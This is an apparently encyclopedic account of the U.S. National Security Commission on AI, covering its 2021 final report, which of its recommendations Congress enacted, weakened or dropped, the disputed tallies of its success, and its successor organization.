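These documents are unusually good evidence that a commission shaped the wording of a law, because the commission's draft came first, the House committee labeled the amendment as the commission's, and the same distinctive phrase appears in all three texts. The documents do not show that the steering committee ever met or changed what the Pentagon bought. Since the law said "may," the secretary could legally have ignored the provision.

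The evidence of influence is weaker for other proposals. The commission wanted the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the secretary of defense, or to the deputy secretary if the secretary delegated the role. Breaking Defense (2020) quotes Langevin as saying at the markup that his subcommittee had moved the center up to the deputy secretary "in line with" the commission's advice. That phrase would be accurate even if he had already wanted the change. Congress enacted the arrangement for two years, with an option to continue it.

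Congress also kept the name of one proposal but changed its purpose. The commission proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give academics computing power and government data, and its draft required a task force to "develop, implement, and sustain" a pilot version. The enacted text, in the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, instead required the task force to investigate whether such a resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a plan.

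### The final report

The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report ran to about 750 pages (Peterson, 2021) and included draft statutes, draft executive orders and detailed plans for agencies. Its sums and deadlines are the 15 commissioners' requests and goals, not evidence of what the government later did.

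The commission's central claim was that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if nothing changed. The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said that American technological dominance was under threat for the first time since World War II, and that the government was not organizing or investing to win. Inside Defense observed that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China. The commission used this competition to justify even its proposals on schools and patents.

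The commission wanted the military to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. This would require shared computing infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing, and the retirement of weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled war. The commission proposed raising the Pentagon's annual AI research spending from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, Army Times reported. The commissioners thought intelligence work would benefit from AI more than any other national security mission, and wanted intelligence agencies to use it at every stage from collection to analysis.

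The commission called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to meeting the 2025 goal. Its proposals included a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of experts from industry and universities, thousands of fellowships, and easier access to visas and green cards for skilled immigrants.

The commission proposed doubling federal spending on nondefense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That meant five doublings from the roughly $1 billion that agencies had requested for 2020. MeriTalk, citing a draft of the report, explained that a new National Technology Foundation would fund academic and small-business research and help turn the results into products. The commission called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment," and VentureBeat reported that it envisioned federal spending eventually reaching hundreds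 of billions. The commission also proposed a new council under the vice president to coordinate technology policy.

The United States relied almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. The commission wanted the government to subsidize domestic production and keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. It also proposed working with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

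**Allies.** The commission proposed that the United States lead a coalition of democracies on emerging technology and set up an international AI research institute. It also proposed reorganizing the State Department to give technology more weight in diplomacy.

The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest at the time. They argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorized their use and the military had designed and tested them properly. But they warned that unchecked use could cause accidental escalation. They proposed that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and discuss with its competitors how AI might affect a crisis.

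**Civil liberties.** The commission proposed that agencies disclose more about their use of AI and that people harmed by a government decision involving AI have a way to challenge it. It also proposed a task force to examine gaps in the protection of privacy and civil rights.

### What it said about safety

The NSCAI's *Final Report* discussed safety mainly in one of its 16 chapters, which concerned whether users could have "justified confidence" in AI systems. The contents page lists separate chapters on autonomous weapons and civil liberties. The eight-page executive summary covered the reliability of AI systems in a single paragraph.

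The NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of the chapter, warned that AI systems were often brittle near the limits of what they could do, and that it was hard to know in advance where those limits were. Attackers could also fool the systems, and human operators might trust them too much or too little. The commissioners thought traditional testing could not deal with these problems and called for "an entirely new type" of testing. They also wanted more research on security and on making systems easier to interpret, standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, continuous monitoring after deployment, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each important agency. A footnote acknowledged that scientists understood less about why, when and how AI systems fail than about the failures of other software or of people.

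The commissioners saw early that evaluating AI would be a scientific problem as well as an administrative one. Their March 2020 list of six research priorities included testing, robustness and interactions among many AI systems.

Neither the executive summary nor the summary of the safety chapter mentions AGI or the possibility that people could lose control of a very capable system. The failures they describe are mostly of tools working badly, such as an image classifier that misidentifies objects. AI researchers had been writing for years about a different problem, in which a system competently pursues a goal its operators never intended.

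The commissioners argued for safety largely on the grounds that it would help AI get adopted. They reasoned that if AI proved unreliable, leaders would not adopt it, operators would not use it and Congress would not fund it. This was probably a persuasive argument to make to the Pentagon, but it offers less guidance on what to do when a system is so useful that everyone wants it before anyone can show it is safe.

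### Closure and successor

The commission stayed open after it delivered the report. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said commissioners would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to implement its recommendations, focusing particularly on the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission shut down in October 2021.

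That month Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit funded by his family's philanthropy, to continue the commission's work. He became the nonprofit's chair, and Bajraktari became its chief executive. Work joined the board, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. They took the name and model from a 1950s project in which the Rockefeller family paid for a group led by Henry Kissinger to study national strategy.

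The new organization could publish reports and press for the NSCAI's unfinished proposals, the kind of continued campaigning that Tama and the Solarium staff considered important. But it had no mandate from Congress, and as a private body it did not have to open its meetings under FACA or release its records under FOIA.

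## How many of the NSCAI's recommendations became law

Congress enacted at least 19 of the commission's recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA and others over the next two years. The total is uncertain because none of the published tallies lists the recommendations counted. The widely repeated claim that the commission's advice entered "over 190 laws" in 2021 can't be right, because Congress did not pass that many laws that year.

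### The published tallies

In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees on March 12, 2021, four commissioners commended Congress for adopting "a number of our recommendations" in the previous year's defense bill, but did not say how many (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021).

Later descriptions were just as vague. In December 2021 the think tank CNAS (2021) published a comment by one of its directors, Martijn Rasser, that "many recommendations are now law." Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, wrote in a statement to Senate leaders that Congress had "passed many of our legislative recommendations into law." Both men may well be right, but their claims can't be checked without a number.

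The most useful figure comes from Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, who told The Batch in November 2021 that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Her count covers only that law, and she did not say how many recommendations the 19 came from. One subject they covered, according to the article, was funding for nondefense AI research.

The following year, Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reported that Representatives Langevin and Stefanik had secured nearly a dozen amendments based on the commission's advice. The amendments were in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill, which still had to pass the House and go through negotiations with the Senate. Adding them to Rigler's 19 would mix proposals approved by one committee with recommendations enacted by Congress.

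Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, gave the highest estimate at a public event in May 2023. According to the transcript, FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), he said the commission had decided to write legislation for Congress, and that "something like two-thirds of it" was now in the NDAA. He was counting only the commission's draft bill text, so his figure excludes every recommendation that came without a draft. He didn't say how many drafts there were, or whether he meant one year's NDAA or several. He made the remark offhand, at an event that his own successor organization co-sponsored, so it is a rough estimate at best.

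The number of recommendations is also hard to determine. Defense Daily counted 35 in the July 2020 batch, and the NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) announced another 66 that October. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, counts 45 in the final report. Adding these totals would count some recommendations twice because the batches overlap. The Digital Service Academy, for instance, appears in both the July batch and the final report.

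Even the figure of 45 depends on what is counted. Schmidt and colleagues explained that the 16 chapters of the final report contain only top-line recommendations, and that separate "Blueprints for Action" set out the steps Congress and the agencies would have to take. One top-line recommendation can include several requests to different parts of the government, so counting the steps would produce a much larger denominator.

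### The claim of 190 laws

The Batch credited the figure of over 190 laws to Wired, which had examined the commission's legacy. The Batch did not list the laws.

The official list of statutes rules out the figure. The National Archives' *Final Listing for the First Session, 117th Congress* has 81 laws for the 2021 session, only 52 of them from before November. None of those 52 has a title that mentions AI. They include laws naming post offices, awarding gold medals to the Capitol Police and starting a dog-training program for veterans. The fiscal 2022 NDAA, the only law of the session certain to contain a group of the commission's proposals, was not enacted until December 27, after The Batch had published its article.

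The list leaves out laws that the previous Congress passed but that took effect in January 2021. The most important is the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). But for the total to reach 190 by the end of October, that Congress would have needed to add nearly 140 laws in its last days, all containing advice from the commission.

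The number probably refers to something smaller than a law, perhaps provisions, since a single NDAA can hold hundreds of them. Others may then have mistakenly written "laws" when they repeated the figure. But even this seems unlikely if the count covers only enacted text, because Rigler's 19 recommendations would have needed about ten provisions each. Someone may instead have counted provisions in bills that were still before Congress in the fall of 2021. Both explanations are guesses. Rigler's claim about 2021, that one law contained 19 recommendations, is safer.

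### What Congress enacted

The table below covers major items from the three defense acts, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The AI initiative act was a division of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, so the two count as one law. The last column compares the statute with the commission's recommendation.

| Commission's proposal | Statute and section | What the statute provides | Result |
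|---|---|---|---|
| A steering committee on emerging technology, led by Pentagon and intelligence officials | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 236 | The secretary of defense may create one; Pentagon members only at first | Weakened |
| Have the head of the Pentagon's AI center report to the secretary of defense or the deputy | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 232 | Reports to the deputy secretary for two years, with an option to continue | Adopted for a limited time |
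| List the administrative tasks best suited to AI and encourage the use of commercial tools | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 234 | The Pentagon must identify at least five management uses for existing AI and test prototypes | Largely adopted |
| Add computational thinking to the military entrance test | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, Title V | A separate test to accompany the main one | Weakened |
| A pilot National AI Research Resource | National AI Initiative Act, section 5106 | A task force to study feasibility and propose a plan | Turned into a study |
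| Set AI readiness goals for the Pentagon | Fiscal 2022 NDAA, section 226 | The Pentagon must review possible uses of AI and set objectives and ways to measure progress | Largely adopted |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Fiscal 2023 NDAA, section 1535 | Scholarships at existing colleges in return for work at the Pentagon | Weakened |
| A National Technology Foundation | CHIPS and Science Act, section 10381 | A technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation | Weakened |
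| Subsidies for American chip factories | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 9902; CHIPS and Science Act, section 102 | A grant program, and later the money for it | Adopted, with other sponsors |

Congress kept the name of the commission's proposed Digital Service Academy but dropped most of the proposal. The commission's July 2020 recommendations, in a copy posted by the law firm DLA Piper (2020), describe an academy that would grow the government's technology talent "from the ground up." The final report proposed a new degree-granting institution. Congress instead created the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, a scholarship program with no campus or faculty. With Honor lists it among the commission's proposals that became law. That is fair if the test is whether Congress acted on the idea, but someone reading only the name would picture a new university.

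Congress made a smaller change to the NSCAI's proposal for the military entrance test. The NSCAI had drafted a new section of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the exam the military uses to match recruits to jobs. The section would have tested skills such as breaking a problem into parts and recognizing patterns, and its score would have counted in the same way as those of the existing sections. Congress copied the list of skills but called for a "special purpose" test alongside the main exam, and dropped the instruction to use the results to place people in jobs.

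Congress was most willing to adopt instructions for the Pentagon to plan, measure or try something, and it tended to scale back proposals for new institutions. This pattern comes from nine items chosen for their importance, so it may not hold across all the recommendations. It does fit the incentives, since a pilot program costs little and provokes little opposition, while a new agency competes with existing ones for money and staff.

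### Proposals that already had sponsors

The commission deserves the least credit for the most expensive items in the table. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories in June 2020, and Congress wrote the subsidy program into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law two months before the commission published its final report. The NSCAI had called for a national strategy and more federal spending on chip research in March 2020, so its support may have helped, but the industry and several senators were pressing for subsidies anyway. The final report added to the pressure on Congress to fund the program, which Congress did in 2022.

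The technology directorate has a similar history. In May 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act, which would have expanded the National Science Foundation and given it a large technology arm. The commission proposed a separate National Technology Foundation only in March 2021. With Honor credits Representatives Mikie Sherrill and Mike Gallagher with leadership on the act and describes how it became part of the CHIPS and Science Act. The directorate that Congress created looks more like the senators' plan than the commission's.

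With Honor also describes the CHIPS and Science Act as investing roughly $280 billion in semiconductor manufacturing. That figure is roughly the total for the whole act, most of which was research spending that Congress authorized but did not fund. The chip programs received about $53 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies. Measuring the commission's influence by the act's dollar value would overstate it, because others had started the law, and counting authorized money as spent would overstate it further.

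The National AI Initiative Act also had earlier sponsors. Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced a bill for a coordinated national AI program in May 2019, before the commission had published anything. The research resource is better evidence of the commission's influence, because the commission proposed it in March 2020 and Heinrich and Portman introduced a bill for the task force that June.

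The NSCAI was not alone in pushing for more AI research money. When it asked Congress to double nondefense AI research funding immediately, it noted in the same document that the president had already proposed a budget that would double it by 2022. The commission's own contribution would have been to make the increase happen sooner, so a tally that credits it with the whole increase also counts the president's proposal.

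The evidence of the commission's influence is strongest for the smaller personnel and management measures, most of which few people outside the Pentagon would notice. As with the steering committee, the commission drafted the entrance test first, and its wording reappears in the law. Few legislators would have proposed a computational-thinking test for recruits on their own.

### Section 247: making the Pentagon reply

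Agencies can usually ignore a commission's report, but section 247 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA required the Pentagon to respond to the NSCAI's. The provision began as an amendment by Representative Chrissy Houlahan, according to With Honor, whose advocacy arm supported it.

The section ordered the secretary of defense to send the congressional defense committees a report every year for two years. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required a decision on each recommendation that concerned the Pentagon:

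- If the secretary intended to carry it out, the report had to give a timeline, a plan and any extra money or legal authority required.
- If the secretary thought it unwise or impossible, the report had to explain why.
- If the Pentagon was already doing the same thing through a separate effort, the report had to justify that conclusion.

The Pentagon also had to brief the committees at least once a year on its progress, the programs it was running to carry out the recommendations, and how much it was spending on them.

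The last of the three categories helps in judging the commission's influence, because it made the Pentagon distinguish programs the commission had prompted from those already under way. An outside researcher could hardly do that without access to internal plans. But the Pentagon had reasons to say it was already doing what the commission wanted, since the claim would have taken no effort and made it look forward-thinking.

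The section covered only advice to the Pentagon, so Congress learned nothing from it about recommendations to the State Department or the National Science Foundation. It did not require the Pentagon to publish its reports. The defense secretary could reject any recommendation but had to give reasons.

Public evidence about what followed comes from reviews with other purposes. The main one is the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DoD OIG, 2024), which examined how well the office, which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was managing AI. The evaluation found that the office was overdue on required work and made two recommendations to its chief. The inspector general had already confirmed that the office had carried out one of them, and classed the other as "resolved," meaning that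 managers had agreed to act or had proposed a fix. The evaluation did not grade the NSCAI's proposals individually, but it gives reason to doubt that everything Congress ordered on AI happened on time.

### What lasted

The Pentagon has since reversed one of the commission's best-known successes. The commission wanted the head of military AI to be close to the top of the department, and Congress agreed in the fiscal 2021 act. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the new AI office and had it report directly to her. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it down a level, under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called this "an effective demotion."

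Feinberg argued in his memo that the move would connect AI research more closely with its use in the field. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the AI center's first director, disagreed. He thought taking an office away from the deputy secretary signaled to the rest of the military that it was no longer a priority, whatever the intention. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could settle the matter by law. In the fiscal 2024 NDAA, Congress had ordered the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, to report directly to the secretary.

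Several other items had expiry dates. The two-year reporting duty in section 247 ended in December 2023. The original text of section 236 allowed the steering committee to lapse in October 2024. The research resource task force published its plan in January 2023, and the law then required it to disband. A year later the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the resource, which is close to what the commission had asked for. A count made in 2021 would not have included the pilot, because Congress had enacted only a study by then.

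Other parts have a later end date or none. The National AI Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, runs until January 2031 under its founding law. Congress set no end date for the technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. As of 2026, the larger civilian programs that the commission backed alongside other sponsors are therefore authorized for longer than some of the Pentagon measures it drafted itself.

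### How the unit changes the success rate

The success rate depends on the total by which Rigler's 19 recommendations are divided. It is 42 percent of the 45 recommendations in the final report, but 19 percent of the 101 in the July and October 2020 batches. The March 2020 batch belongs in that second total too, and adding only its 15 or so workforce proposals lowers the rate to about 16 percent. If the count is of laws the commission influenced rather than recommendations, the total is one.

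The 42 percent figure is the hardest to defend, because Congress passed the law before the final report existed. But 16 percent is too low. The commission published its October batch after both chambers had passed their versions of the bill, so only the final negotiators could have used it. Many recommendations also did not need a law. In October, for example, the NSCAI advised the Pentagon's research office to publish a list of research goals for industry. The right denominator would be the number of requests to Congress that arrived in time for the bill, which nobody has published.

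The adoption rate depends as much on how strictly success is defined as on the denominator. All nine items in the table became law in some form, but Congress adopted most of what the commission wanted on four of them, or 44 percent. If proposals with earlier sponsors are also excluded, the chip subsidies no longer count and the total falls to three. None of these figures is an estimate of the commission's overall record, because the table leaves out everything Congress rejected.

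The NSCAI's rates of 42 and 16 percent are not directly comparable with Tama's, which FDD summarizes as about 31 percent full adoption for commissions not prompted by a crisis. Tama counted only each commission's main recommendations, and he gave credit for changes in agency policy as well as new laws. A fair comparison would require scoring the NSCAI by his method.

Like Tama's adoption rates, a tally of the NSCAI's proposals gives easy and hard ones the same weight. When the commission delivered its final report, Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the staff hoped to see action within six months on the "low-hanging fruit," which he separated from the "big moves." A commission could raise its score by making dozens of modest requests and leaving out the ambitious ones. A major proposal that failed, such as the technology council under the vice president, lowers the NSCAI's score only as much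 as a rejected training course would.

The 19 enacted recommendations are still good evidence that the commission had willing partners in Congress and could turn its advice into text that legislators would use, as it had set out to do from the start. Schmidt, its chair, recalled asking a friend with a doctorate on commissions why most of them fail, and being told that people write an admirable report and then nothing happens.

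Schmidt also described how the commission had influence beyond legislation. Some of its staff later took government jobs, and he called them "your emissaries." At the same 2023 event, recorded by FDD, he said he had recently gone to the State Department to talk about AI and found that an official in the room, Seth Center, had worked on the commission.

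## NSCAI proposals that Congress did not enact

Congress did not create the White House technology council, the civilian digital reserve or the independent technology agency that the NSCAI proposed. It also spent far less on AI research than the commission wanted and did not change the limits on green cards. Hardly any of these proposals lost a vote. Senators filed some as amendments that went no further. Negotiators dropped one from a larger bill, and a House committee has twice approved another that has not become law.

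| Proposal | How far it got in Congress | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | Study enacted in the fiscal 2021 NDAA; House committee approved a permanent version in 2024 and 2026 | Pilot running; permanent version not enacted |
| White House technology council | Senate amendment filed in May 2021 | No statute |
| Civilian digital reserve corps | Senate amendment filed in May 2021 | No statute |
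| Digital Service Academy | Replaced by a Pentagon scholarship program | Scholars attend existing universities |
| National Technology Foundation | Replaced by a directorate in the National Science Foundation | No separate agency |
| $32 billion a year for AI research by 2026 | Funding grew much more slowly | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| More green cards for scientists and engineers | House passed a related measure in 2022; final law omitted it | No statute |
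| New National Defense Education Act | House committee approved narrower AI education bills | Narrower bills cleared committee in June |
| Privacy and civil-liberties task force | Commission asked Congress or the president to create it | No statute; White House rules cover part of the subject |

### The National AI Research Resource

Research on the most capable AI models takes computing power that large technology companies have and most universities lack. NSCAI's *Chapter 11* (2021), the final report's detailed plan for research, called this gap the "compute divide" and warned that it was influencing which questions academics pursued. The commission proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give verified researchers and students time on cloud computers, access to government and private datasets stored alongside them, teaching materials, and technical help. The commission wanted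 to work through companies to avoid the cost of building a federal data center.

In March 2020 the commission recommended a task force to study a National AI Research Resource and a pilot program, but Congress enacted only the study. A year later the commission urged Congress to fund whatever the task force designed, starting at $30 million a year. The task force's plan, published in January 2023, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, which is more than $430 million a year, or about 14 times the commission's figure. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the commission meant $30 million as a starting level and expected companies to add to it. Still, the higher estimate gave any member of Congress who had liked the idea because it was cheap a reason to reconsider.

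The executive branch went ahead without a new law. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, told the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot within 90 days. The foundation did so in January 2024, nearly four years after the commission had asked for one. Axios (2024) described a two-year program that would give researchers computing power, data, software and training. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot was still serving researchers in June 2026, according to *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, an article by MacKenzie for an advocacy group that supports the program.

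Supporters want a statute because the pilot lasts only as long as the National Science Foundation is willing and able to pay for it. The House Science Committee approved their bill, the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act, in September 2024 along with eight other AI bills, but that Congress ended without enacting it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* reported that the bill would establish a full-scale version of the pilot at the foundation.

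Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in April 2026. One of them was Martin Heinrich, whom Senator Warner had originally picked for the NSCAI. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0, after adding a requirement that the resource's parts be able to work together. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that vote as the latest action. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after 2024.

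Cost may be part of the reason for the delay, though authorizing the program would not commit Congress to fund it. Partisan conflict can't explain the delay, since nobody on the committee voted no. The need for a new agency can't explain it either, because the National Science Foundation would run the resource. Industry is not an obvious opponent, since House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists a technology trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, among its endorsers.

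The most likely obstacle is that the bill has many supporters but no deadline. Congress created the task force in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which was going to pass anyway, while the permanent resource has moved through committee as a separate bill. The pilot may also have made a statute less urgent by giving researchers part of what they wanted, though this is speculation.

### Research money and scholarships

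Cost is a better explanation for the shortfall in research funding. The commission wanted nondefense spending on AI research to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. The government spent about $3.3 billion in 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That is roughly three times the 2020 level but only a fifth of the target. To reach the 2026 target, Congress would have had to increase the budget almost tenfold in one year.

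Congress never voted on the plan as a whole because it sets research budgets agency by agency in its annual appropriations. NSCAI had anticipated the difficulty in March 2020, when it explained that most of its defense requests could be funded within the Pentagon's existing total, while its nondefense requests required higher totals for the agencies concerned. The National Science Foundation, with a total budget of around $9 billion, could not have found sums on this scale by cutting other research.

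The target is also questionable on its merits. The National Science Foundation had turned away $185 million in highly rated proposals, which is much better evidence for a doubling than for a thirtyfold increase. Private investment in AI has meanwhile grown greatly, passing $109 billion in 2024.

CSIS thinks public money is still needed alongside private money because companies underinvest in early research whose benefits go mostly to others. Its examples include privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally). This is a good argument for spending more than $3.3 billion, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is $5 billion or $32 billion. CSIS concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible.

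The commission also wanted a second National Defense Education Act. Congress passed the first in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to pay for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. NSCAI's *Chapter 10* (2021) proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), at a cost of $7.2 billion over five years. Undergraduates would get full tuition, room and board, plus $40,000 a year. Congress would also pay for after-school and summer programs and for recruiting and training teachers.

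Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The commission proposed a second such act, but no comparable event prompted Congress to pass it. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still urging Congress to pass a law modeled on the 1958 act.

The bills now before Congress that come closest to the commission's plan are much narrower. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 33–0 for the NSF AI Education Act, which supports scholarships, fellowships and teacher training in AI. It had approved an earlier version in 2024. It also voted 34–1 for the LIFT AI Act, which would fund AI lessons for schoolchildren and their teachers. Both bills work through the National Science Foundation, which the Science Committee oversees. The commission's plan would also have needed the committees responsible for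 general education. Only the states could carry out one part of the plan, a proposal to require statistics in middle school and computer science in high school.

### The council, the reserve and the technology foundation

Some of the failed proposals would have cost little. On May 26, 2021, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, filed several amendments to a large technology bill, and the Congressional Record (2021) prints them in full. One would have created the civilian digital reserve and authorized $16 million for it. Another, which he filed with the Republican Ben Sasse, would have created the White House council. Each was "ordered to lie on the table," which in the Senate means that an amendment is available for debate, not that senators have rejected it, but neither became law.

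NSCAI's *Chapter 6* modeled the reserve on the military reserves. Technologists with other jobs would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. Bennet's version was a pilot program of at least six years in the White House Office of Management and Budget. Full-time leaders would run small teams that agencies could call on. Students could get full scholarships in return for six years in the reserve. His text set the minimum service at 30 days a year in one place and 38 in another.

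NSCAI proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council to settle disagreements within the White House. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* pointed out that separate bodies handled national security, economic policy and science, and that only the president or vice president could reconcile them. The council would bring officials from these bodies together under the vice president, and a new presidential assistant would run it day to day. It would write a national technology strategy covering AI and other emerging fields.

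Bennet and Sasse's amendment closely follows the commission's draft. Both texts list the same members in the same order and describe the council as a "forum for balancing national security, economic, and technology considerations." The same kind of evidence links the commission to the Pentagon steering committee, which Congress did enact. Ready-made text and sponsors from both parties were evidently not enough to get the council enacted. The steering committee also had the support of the subcommittee writing its part of the NDAA, while Bennet and Sasse tried to add the council to another senator's bill on the Senate floor.

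A president could also have created the council without Congress. The commission had drafted an executive order to do this, printed ready for signature in *Chapter 9* (NSCAI, 2021), but Biden never signed it. Presidents usually prefer to organize their own staff, and a new assistant with authority over technology would have taken some influence from the advisers already there. SCSP, the commission's successor organization, later complained in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* that the country "still has no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage."

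The National Technology Foundation, a far bigger proposal, would have been an independent agency alongside the National Science Foundation, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year. Some of its program managers could have funded risky projects, like those at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The commission wanted this money to add to existing research budgets, and admitted that setting up a new institution would be hard.

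The bill that Bennet was trying to amend already proposed a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead of a new agency, and Congress enacted a version of that proposal in 2022. Legislators either accepted the commission's argument that the government should fund more applied research or had reached the same view independently, but they did not accept that this required another agency. Using the foundation may well have been the better decision, since it already had staff, grant procedures and relationships with universities.

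### The academy and the defense committees

The commission proposed a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would train technologists for the whole civilian government and be run by a new independent agency. Students would spend part of their four years as interns in agencies and companies and then owe the government five years of work, Federal News Network reported in 2020. They would start at GS-7, a junior federal pay grade. The academy's cost, the need for a new agency and the division of jurisdiction among congressional committees all worked against the proposal, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

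One objection to a new university was that the government could instead pay for students to attend existing ones. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in September 2020, commissioner Mignon Clyburn replied that current scholarship programs were too small and would not give graduates a shared professional culture or mission, MeriTalk reported. The government did need more staff with digital skills. One participant in a 2021 discussion of the idea, held by Congress's audit office, GAO, came from an agency with more than 2,000 vacancies requiring such skills. But a new university would have produced no graduates for at least four years after opening, and the vacancies are not evidence that it would have filled them better than a larger scholarship program.

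The academy had an important supporter in Representative Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on House Armed Services. He backed a new institution for training in cyberwarfare and AI, according to Seapower's *Congressman Supports Defense Digital Service Academy for Cyber, AI*. His interest was in the defense workforce, which his committee oversees. A university serving every civilian department would have needed support from the committees responsible for federal employees and education.

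Congress then authorized scholarships for the Pentagon alone. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, expected the department to move slowly until Congress also funded them. By summer 2026 the program was operating as the Cyber Service Academy, and 24 of its scholars were spending eight weeks researching the security of AI and satellite systems, according to the Pentagon's technology office (DoW CIO, 2026).

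Committee boundaries seem to explain why the scholarship program covers only the Pentagon, but they do not explain every failed civilian proposal. Congress put the National AI Initiative Act, a mostly civilian law, into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, so civilian proposals can pass as part of the NDAA when the committees responsible for them agree. The commission often lacked a committee outside defense that wanted its proposal as much as Langevin and Stefanik wanted the Pentagon ones.

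### Green cards and visas

The commission called part of its immigration plan "admittedly bold." It wanted Congress to pass a National Security Immigration Act, which would give permanent residence to anyone who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in the field and posed no security risk. The act would also double the annual number of employment-based green cards to 280,000. Two new visas would admit entrepreneurs and specialists in emerging technologies.

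These immigration changes would have required no new agency and little money, and some defense legislators were already interested. In 2020, a House Armed Services task force endorsed the National Security Innovation Pathway Act as part of a plan to attract and keep foreign scientists and engineers, according to IFP, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration. But the judiciary committees write immigration law, and their leaders had no particular reason to help the armed services committees change it.

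The House passed part of the idea in February 2022 as Section 80303 of the America COMPETES Act. The section would have exempted people with advanced STEM degrees from the green-card caps, according to IFP, which urged Congress to keep it. The final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, did not include the exemption.

Partisan conflict is the most plausible reason Congress dropped the immigration exemption. The House had passed its bill by 222 votes to 210, almost entirely with Democratic support, and the final version needed Republican votes in the Senate. Dropping a disputed section on immigration was an easy way to protect the chip subsidies. But the House vote is weak evidence of members' views on the exemption, which was one section of an enormous bill. The commission had also pointed out that similar proposals had won bipartisan support.

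The executive branch carried out some of the smaller immigration proposals without Congress. The commission had asked it to use an existing rule that lets foreign entrepreneurs stay temporarily to build a company, and the Biden administration revived that program in May 2021. The commission had also asked for clearer standards for the O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability," and the immigration service issued new guidance for STEM applicants in January 2022. It is unclear whether the commission prompted either step. A later administration can withdraw both, and only Congress can raise the green-card caps.

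### Privacy and civil liberties

Congress did not create the task force at the center of NSCAI's privacy proposals, although the proposals were inexpensive and did not require a permanent agency. The commission had left the hardest decisions to the task force. NSCAI's *Chapter 8* says the commission would "not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what government AI should be allowed to do. The task force would have recommended laws, including rules on when agencies should publish assessments of an AI system's risks.

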